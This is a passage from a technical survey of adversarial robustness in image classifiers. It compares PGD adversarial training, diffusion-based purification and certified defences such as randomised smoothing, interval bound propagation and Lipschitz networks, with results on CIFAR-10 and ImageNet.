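An average can hide large losses in particular classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, took an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and trained it for ten more epochs on PGD images with ε = 0.03, about twice the usual limit. They then computed the error rate for each of the thousand classes:

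| Training | Clean error, mean | Clean error, standard deviation | Error under PGD, mean | Error under PGD, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 15.65 | 94.06% | 4.71 |
| PGD | 32.17% | 17.78 | 70.32% | 15.77 |

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more for some classes than for others. The standard deviation of the clean error across classes rose by about two points, whereas an equal loss in every class would have left it unchanged. The rise was slightly larger with a corrected set of labels, so mislabelled test images do not explain it. Under attack, the ordinary network is equally bad on almost all classes, and adversarial training helps some of them much more than others.

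These results come from one short run on one architecture, and the increase in spread is small next to the 11-point rise in the average error. Still, they show that a single robust accuracy is a poor measure of how safe any particular class is.

Amerehi and Healy reduced the spread slightly by adding labels for image transformations to the training targets. They also report that this cut the error under PGD at ε = 0.03 to 32.70%, which would mean a robust accuracy of 67%. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench achieves 62.12% at about half that ε. They tested only with PGD, so masked gradients are a more likely explanation than a real gain of that size.

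### Changes outside the training ball

PGD training lowers the loss within a ball of radius ε around each training example, but the objective does not constrain the loss outside those balls. A larger ε allows the attacker every perturbation in the smaller ball plus others, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. Measuring a network's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 does not show how fast it falls at larger ε.

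Training against perturbations bounded in one norm can leave a network vulnerable to those bounded in another, since each norm allows different changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of 4/255. The network's accuracy was 71.0% under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8.

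They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, which a person would barely recognise as an attack. When the attacker could choose between a rotation and shift or an L∞ perturbation for each image, the same network's accuracy was 8.7%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts protected against them but gave no robustness to L∞ perturbations.

An adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker can repaint freely, also falls outside the usual limits. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and contains 75 colour values. If each value changes by its full range, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of 8.7 and an L1 norm of 75. The common limits are 0.03, 0.5 and 12, so robustness within any of them gives little reason to expect protection against patches.

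Common corruptions, such as fog, blur and sensor noise, involve no attacker, but they too can change pixels by far more than ε. In the experiment by Amerehi and Healy, PGD training raised the average error over 15 corruptions from 58.06% to 71.41%. Much of that increase may reflect the network's lower clean accuracy. AdvProp had improved both clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions, so training on perturbed images does not have to cause this harm.

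### Training against several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of perturbation, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in two ways. The "max" strategy runs each attack separately and trains on whichever perturbed image has the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed images, much like ordinary augmentation with several transformations.

Their theoretical results suggest that this may not always work. In the distribution with one reliable feature and many weak ones, an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the reliable feature, x₁, but can hardly move the average of the weak features. An L∞ attacker with ε = 2η can reverse that average but can hardly move x₁. A positive example under the L∞ attack then looks the same as a negative example under the L1 attack, because both have a positive x₁ and weak features that point to the negative class.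 No classifier can label both correctly, so the average accuracy over the two attacks is at most 50%.

The loss in accuracy was smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, the max strategy reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 for each image. Separate networks reached 71.0% under L∞ and 66.2% under L1. A single network could at best have matched the lower figure, so covering both norms reduced accuracy by about five points.

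Maini and colleagues built the choice of norm into the attack itself. At each step, their multi steepest descent (MSD) computes the best move under each norm, projects each result onto the corresponding ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The search can thus switch norms on the way. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. The last column counts an image only if it survives every attack under all three norms:

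| Training | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD training achieves three times the combined robustness of L∞ training, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower and its L∞ robustness three points lower. The network trained only on L1 perturbations did well against the L1 PGD attack used in its training but failed against gradient-free attacks. Croce and Hein later showed that the usual L1 version of PGD is too weak, so the other L1 figures may also overstate robustness somewhat.

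Even on MNIST, which is usually considered easy, Tramèr and Boneh's best network kept only 52.4% accuracy against attacks in all three norms (L∞, L1 and L2), and MSD reached 58.4%. Like the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, Tramèr and Boneh's networks threshold their input pixels, so PGD has no gradient to follow under L1 and L2. Training with PGD therefore leaves them vulnerable to attacks that push single pixels past the threshold.

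A network that resists each of several attacks may still fail when someone combines them. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by part of the permitted amount and used the rest of the budget for an L∞ perturbation. Against networks trained on both kinds of change, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

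Training time is a further obstacle, since it grows in proportion to the number of separate attacks in both of their strategies.

### When the label stops being right

Training and testing both keep the original label for every image in the ball. This assumes that no permitted perturbation changes what the image shows. The assumption seemed safe for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the perturbations that fool ordinary networks are nearly invisible.

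Bartoldson and colleagues checked it on their most robust network, which had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They asked three members of their own team, and GPT-4, to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong, and to rate their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the attacked images correctly. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

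Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had created a recognisable picture of something else. The rest did not clearly show any class.

The separation that Yang and colleagues measured does not rule this out. No CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog lies within 8/255 of a photograph of a cat, but an attacker can create an image between them, outside the data set, that looks like a dog. The nearest-class classifier would still label it "cat", and the benchmark would count that as correct, although most people would disagree.

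The 90% estimate is rough. It rests on three people who knew the purpose of the study, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 images that the network got right. Some of those images may also be invalid, which would lower the figure. But CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misclassify some of them even without an attack.

A score of 100% is the wrong target for the benchmark, because a network that scored well above 90% would have to give the original label to pictures in which people no longer see that class. The best network is about 17 points below human accuracy, compared with 26 points below a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

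However, a fixed list of exclusions would not be fair to every model. AutoAttack makes new images for each network, so an image that became invalid in an attack on one network may stay valid in an attack on another. The 727 images are also all ones the network misclassified, so removing them could only raise its score. Bartoldson and colleagues think the real solution is to redefine the attack so that it permits only changes that preserve the label.

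The problem may get worse as defences improve. They cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Their own preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training create invalid images too. If so, adversarial training would sometimes teach a network to call a picture a cat after the perturbation has made it look like a dog. This would be an extreme case of the label noise that Dong and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

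## Diffusion purification and certified defences

A PGD-trained network classifies an image in one pass, like an ordinary network, but the only evidence for its robustness is that known attacks have failed. Diffusion purification and certified defences are serious alternatives. Diffusion purification needs no adversarial training, but it uses extra computation to clean each image before classification. Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction, but this usually reduces accuracy or speed.

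### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Neither network sees adversarial examples during training. To classify an image x, DiffPure first mixes it with Gaussian noise η:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The number a depends on a setting t*, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise).

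On CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, a is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 colour levels out of 255. The attacker can change each value by at most 8 levels, so the noise largely masks the perturbation.

Adding noise provably brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise erases the object in the picture, so robust accuracy first rises and then falls as the diffusion timestep t* increases. The theorem gives no guarantee for a single image, and the diffusion model may return a natural-looking picture of a different class, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*.

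In its first results, DiffPure was more robust than adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that architecture without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training.

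DiffPure's main attraction was protection against attacks not seen in training. A ResNet-50 trained against L∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 19.2% under L2 attacks with ε = 1, and 4.8% under small spatial distortions. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same attacks.

### Better gradients, lower accuracy

A white-box attacker has to compute the pixel gradient through every denoising step, and ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory because it stores all the intermediate results. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice.

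Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test for deterministic networks, was 63.60%, so AutoAttack was much weaker here than PGD with averaged gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reported a similar accuracy for DiffPure, 45.83%.

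GDMP, a variant that guides the denoising back towards the input image, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Without guidance, the same method scored 38.44%. When the input is adversarial, the guidance can restore the perturbation along with the image content it was meant to preserve.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made exact gradients practical in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their attack saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the step during the backward pass. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long. Under this attack, DiffPure kept 45.69% accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images, so the shortcut used by Lee and Kim had been quite accurate.

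Du and colleagues also classified 50 purified copies of each image and combined the predictions. This raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy to 42.75%. Combining predictions makes the most common prediction more likely to be the final one, and for many attacked images that prediction is wrong.

On ImageNet, the same procedure reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from the original 40.93% to 22%. The test used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about four points, but the drop is much larger than that. The PGD-trained ResNet-50 of Mao and colleagues kept 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. DiffPure's early lead over adversarial training has therefore disappeared on both data sets.

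### One purification or many

Because purification is random, the classifier can label the same attacked image correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If each purification leads to the right answer 90% of the time, the defence will probably pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counts an image as broken if any of several purified copies is misclassified. It also corrects errors in earlier attack code, including rounding that made the forward and backward computations use slightly different time steps. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Counting any misclassification is stricter than measuring the accuracy of a single or combined prediction, so this result does not contradict the figures from Du and colleagues. The stricter measure matters most where attackers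 can retry freely, as with spam filters. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness.

Kassis and colleagues also dispute that purification necessarily returns attacked images to the natural distribution. The denoiser is a neural network, and an attack that follows the full gradient can steer it towards an image of the wrong class. Their strongest attack makes smooth changes across many pixels and reduces accuracy to about zero, even with a majority vote. It limits perceptual difference instead of an L-p norm, so it belongs to a different threat model.

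Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to come from its randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, even under their original attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that purification works mostly by evading the attacker's best direction, not by removing the perturbation. It proposes adding adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training, which brings back some of the computation that purification was supposed to avoid.

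Purification can reduce the robustness of a PGD-trained classifier. Under Lee and Kim's attack, it lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that combining the two methods helped, but they tested it with a weaker attack.

### Faster and stronger purifiers

Lee and Kim improved DiffPure by purifying each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.82%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, however, their method takes 47 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure.

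NADD, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, needs 1.08 seconds. It uses a newer diffusion model with far fewer steps and adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognisable, it pulls the early denoising steps towards a random point near the input:

target = x + u, with κ_min ≤ ‖u‖₂ ≤ κ_max

The lower limit keeps the target away from the input, which may be adversarial. The pull weakens as the noise decreases. It stops before the last steps, because robust accuracy is close to zero when it continues to the end.

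On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, NADD reached 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained networks of the same architecture reached about 66% under PGD. NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's robustness.

They also claim a record robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255. The comparison behind this claim is unreliable because their table is labelled as AutoAttack results but repeats baseline figures that Lee and Kim measured with PGD. The baselines are also older ResNet-50 networks. Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% under AutoAttack by adversarially training a larger network with generated images.

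Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, purify by optimisation. At each step, their method adds a little noise to one copy of the image and more noise to another, then denoises both. The result from the noisier copy, u_c, is smoother and retains less of the perturbation, while the other result, u_f, retains more detail. The image moves towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

With γ = 1, the target is the detailed version. The best L∞ results came from γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

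TARO had 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack used an approximate gradient. When AutoAttack followed the full purification process, accuracy fell to 71.09% on a sample of 128 images. A version with an additional model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.50%, but this requires training that model on generated attacks. DiffPure's accuracy was also high until others tested it with more suitable attacks, which were stronger than AutoAttack. Independent evaluation could therefore lower TARO's figures considerably.

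### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model that accepts class labels can classify images by itself. The program adds noise to the image, asks the model to denoise it as a cat, then as a dog, and so on, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) writes the score for class y as

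score(y) = −average of w_t ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖² / d

Here x_t is the image at noise level t, h is the denoised result, w_t is a weight and d is the number of pixel values. The average covers many noise levels and random draws. A softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. This amounts to applying Bayes' theorem with equal prior probabilities for all classes, because the score approximates how probable the image is under each class.

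*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) uses this approach without adversarial training, and first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the model. It reports 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 and good results against unfamiliar threats. The method combines randomness with an optimisation loop, so it is hard to evaluate for the same reasons as purification.

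It needs more computation as the number of classes grows. If the average used 100 noisy versions of an image, CIFAR-10 would need 1,000 denoising passes per prediction and ImageNet 100,000. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical for deployment, and even for a full evaluation on ImageNet.

### Why an attack cannot supply a proof

PGD training lowers the highest loss that PGD can find in the epsilon ball. That loss is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the ball, so it cannot prove robustness, which requires an upper bound.

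An outside verifier can sometimes prove that a small PGD-trained network is robust, but exact verification takes too long for large networks, and fast approximate bounds are usually too loose. Certified defences avoid this problem by making the proof part of the design.

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived a simple L2 guarantee for smoothed classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A smoothed classifier can be built from any classifier f. It returns the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. This class is called A and has probability p_A, while the next most likely class, B, has probability p_B.

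A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images. How far p_A falls depends on where in the cloud f predicts A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, p_A falls furthest when f predicts A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the perturbation moves the cloud towards the other side.

Only the position along δ matters in this case, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary normal variable. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. Shifting the cloud by ‖δ‖₂ leaves class A with a probability of at least

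Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

By the same argument, the probability of class B can rise to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Class A stays ahead as long as the first value exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, which gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.12 = 0.53. For a perturbation of length 0.5, class A has a probability of at least 44% and class B at most 39%, so the prediction stays the same. For one of length 0.6, the guarantee no longer applies, though the prediction may still be correct.

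Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. They computed a lower bound on p_A and assigned all the remaining probability to one other class, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example this gives 0.42. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

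The classifier f learns to recognise noisy images through ordinary data augmentation with Gaussian noise. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, noise training alone gave no robustness to AutoAttack, but smoothing uses much larger noise and takes a majority vote over noisy copies at prediction time. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical L2 length of 28, about 50 times the radius in the example.

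In randomized smoothing, a larger noise level σ can certify a larger radius, but it also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5.

The L2 guarantee carries over poorly to L∞. An L2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only a third of one colour level, while the usual L∞ test limit is four levels.

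### Certifying an ordinary classifier with a denoiser

The proof makes no assumptions about f, so f can consist of several networks. Hadi Salman and others used this in 2020 to put a denoiser in front of a classifier that had never seen noisy images. Nicholas Carlini and others replaced their denoiser with a diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). For each image, their method does the following:

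1. Add Gaussian noise of size σ.
2. Find the noise level at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, and rescale the image to match. In the notation used for DiffPure, a = 1/(1 + σ²), with σ on the diffusion model's pixel scale.
3. Remove the noise in a single denoising step.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with new noise, count the predictions, and compute the radius.

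Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71% for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, although neither the denoiser nor the classifier was trained for the purpose. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the same limit was 65.5% after the classifier was trained further on denoised images.

The procedure closely resembles DiffPure, which classifies a single random result and gives no guarantee. Smoothing classifies thousands of random results and derives a guarantee from how often each class is predicted. Diffusion classifiers can also serve as f, which gives them a certificate but requires even more computation.

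Kassis and colleagues object that such guarantees cover only small L2 perturbations and need thousands of samples per image. An attacker can make changes outside the certified radius that are still hard to see. This limits the proof's usefulness, but the proof still holds within that radius.

### Sending an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates limits on every value inside the network. Suppose an image has two pixels with the values 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. The first pixel x₁ then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second pixel x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Let the first layer compute

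h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, reached at the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂. The highest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. All these values are positive, so the ReLU does not change them.

Suppose the correct logit minus the wrong one is

m = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.4

For the original image, m is 0.7, so the prediction is correct. The interval calculation gives a lower limit of 0.6 − 1.1 + 0.4 = −0.1, which does not rule out a misclassification. But m here equals 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4, and its minimum is 0.1, so no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. IBP cannot prove this because its lower limit combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single image produces both.

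With half the perturbation, 0.05 per pixel, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.3 and proves the prediction safe.

For a layer with weights W and biases b, an interval with centre c and half-width r becomes an interval with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. Overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, so the final interval is usually too wide to be useful unless the network was trained for interval bound propagation (IBP).

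Interval bound propagation (IBP) training, which Sven Gowal and others developed for larger networks in 2018, makes tight intervals part of the objective. It combines the lowest possible logit for the correct class with the highest possible logits for the others, and minimises the cross-entropy of this combination, which is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Training usually starts with a tiny ε and increases it gradually, because the bounds are extremely loose at first. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, but this restricts what it can represent and lowers clean accuracy.

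### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how quickly the network's output can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz under L2 if its output never moves further than its input. Rotations and ReLU have this property, and so does any network built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers.

If the vector of logits moves by at most ‖δ‖₂, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 · ‖δ‖₂. The certified radius is therefore the gap between the two highest logits, divided by √2. A gap of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.21. One pass through the network produces both the prediction and the certificate, with no random sampling.

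It is hard to keep every layer within the limit without making the network too weak. Designers often use weight matrices that preserve length, and train the network to produce larger gaps between logits. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024), by Kai Hu and others, reached about 87% clean accuracy and 78% proved accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the help of generated training images. The proofs cover L2 perturbations of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the usual 0.5.

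Networks can also be built to be 1-Lipschitz under L∞. One design uses units that compute the largest absolute difference between their inputs and a set of learned values. If every input changes by at most ε, so does the output. SortNet, a more general version that Bohang Zhang and others published in 2022, reached about 55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 40% certified accuracy at ε = 8/255.

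### Adversarial examples inside certified training

Minimising the PGD loss leaves nothing proved, while minimising the IBP bound restricts the network more than necessary. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), by Alessandro De Palma and others, mixes them:

L = (1 − λ) L_PGD + λ L_IBP

If the PGD loss for an image is 0.6 and the IBP bound is 2.4, λ = 0.25 gives a training loss of 1.05. This mixed loss is not a guarantee, because it may be lower than the true maximum. After training, a slower verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and tries to prove each prediction, which can take minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, the method reached about 53% clean and 35% proved accuracy at 8/255, and about 80% and 63% at 2/255.

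A related method, SABR, uses PGD to find an adversarial example and then propagates a small interval around it instead of one covering the whole ball. The small interval gives tighter bounds and concentrates training on a harmful region, but the final proof must still cover the whole ball.

Adversarial training can also improve randomised smoothing. In 2019, Salman and others used PGD to attack a model's average prediction over several noisy copies of each image, then trained the model on the resulting images with noise added. This makes the correct class more common among the noisy copies, which increases the certified radius. The guarantee still comes from the smoothing calculation.

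### Proved and tested accuracy

The table lists proved accuracy separately from accuracy under attack. PGD-trained networks were tested against AutoAttack. DiffPure was tested against PGD or Auto-PGD with exact, averaged gradients. NADD was tested against PGD on CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack on ImageNet, also with averaged gradients. The DiffPure figures are for a single purification and come from 510 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. The work listed for smoothing includes computing the certificate.

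| Data and limit | Defence | Clean | Tested | Proved | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | PGD training, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | None | One pass |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | DiffPure | 89.00% | 45.69% | None | About 100 denoising steps |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | None | Fewer than 40 denoising steps |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | PGD and IBP losses mixed | About 53% | | About 35% | One pass, plus up to minutes for a proof |
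| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | About 55% | | About 40% | One pass |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74% | 82.32% | None | One pass |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | DiffPure | 90.79% | 70.00% | None | Many denoising steps |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | About 91% | | 65.5% | Thousands of denoised copies |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | Lipschitz-constrained network | About 87% | | About 78% | One pass |
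| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | PGD training, ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% | None | One pass |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | DiffPure, ResNet-50 | 75% | 24% | None | 4.1 seconds |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | NADD, ResNet-50 | 76.23% | 44.23% | None | 1.1 seconds |
| ImageNet, L2 0.5 | Smoothing | About 67% | | 49% | Thousands of noisy copies |
| ImageNet, L2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | About 83% | | 71% | Thousands of denoised copies |

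Rows can be compared directly only if they use the same data, norm and ε. For example, the 71% accuracy proved on ImageNet is not a better result than the 56.42% that PGD training kept under attack, because the two use different norms. An L∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the limit in the smoothing result.

Even within one threat model, tested and certified results are not directly comparable, because testing against attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and certification gives a lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, the PGD-trained network is robust on at most 73.71% of test images and SortNet on at least about 40%, so the PGD-trained network's true lead is at most about 34 points.
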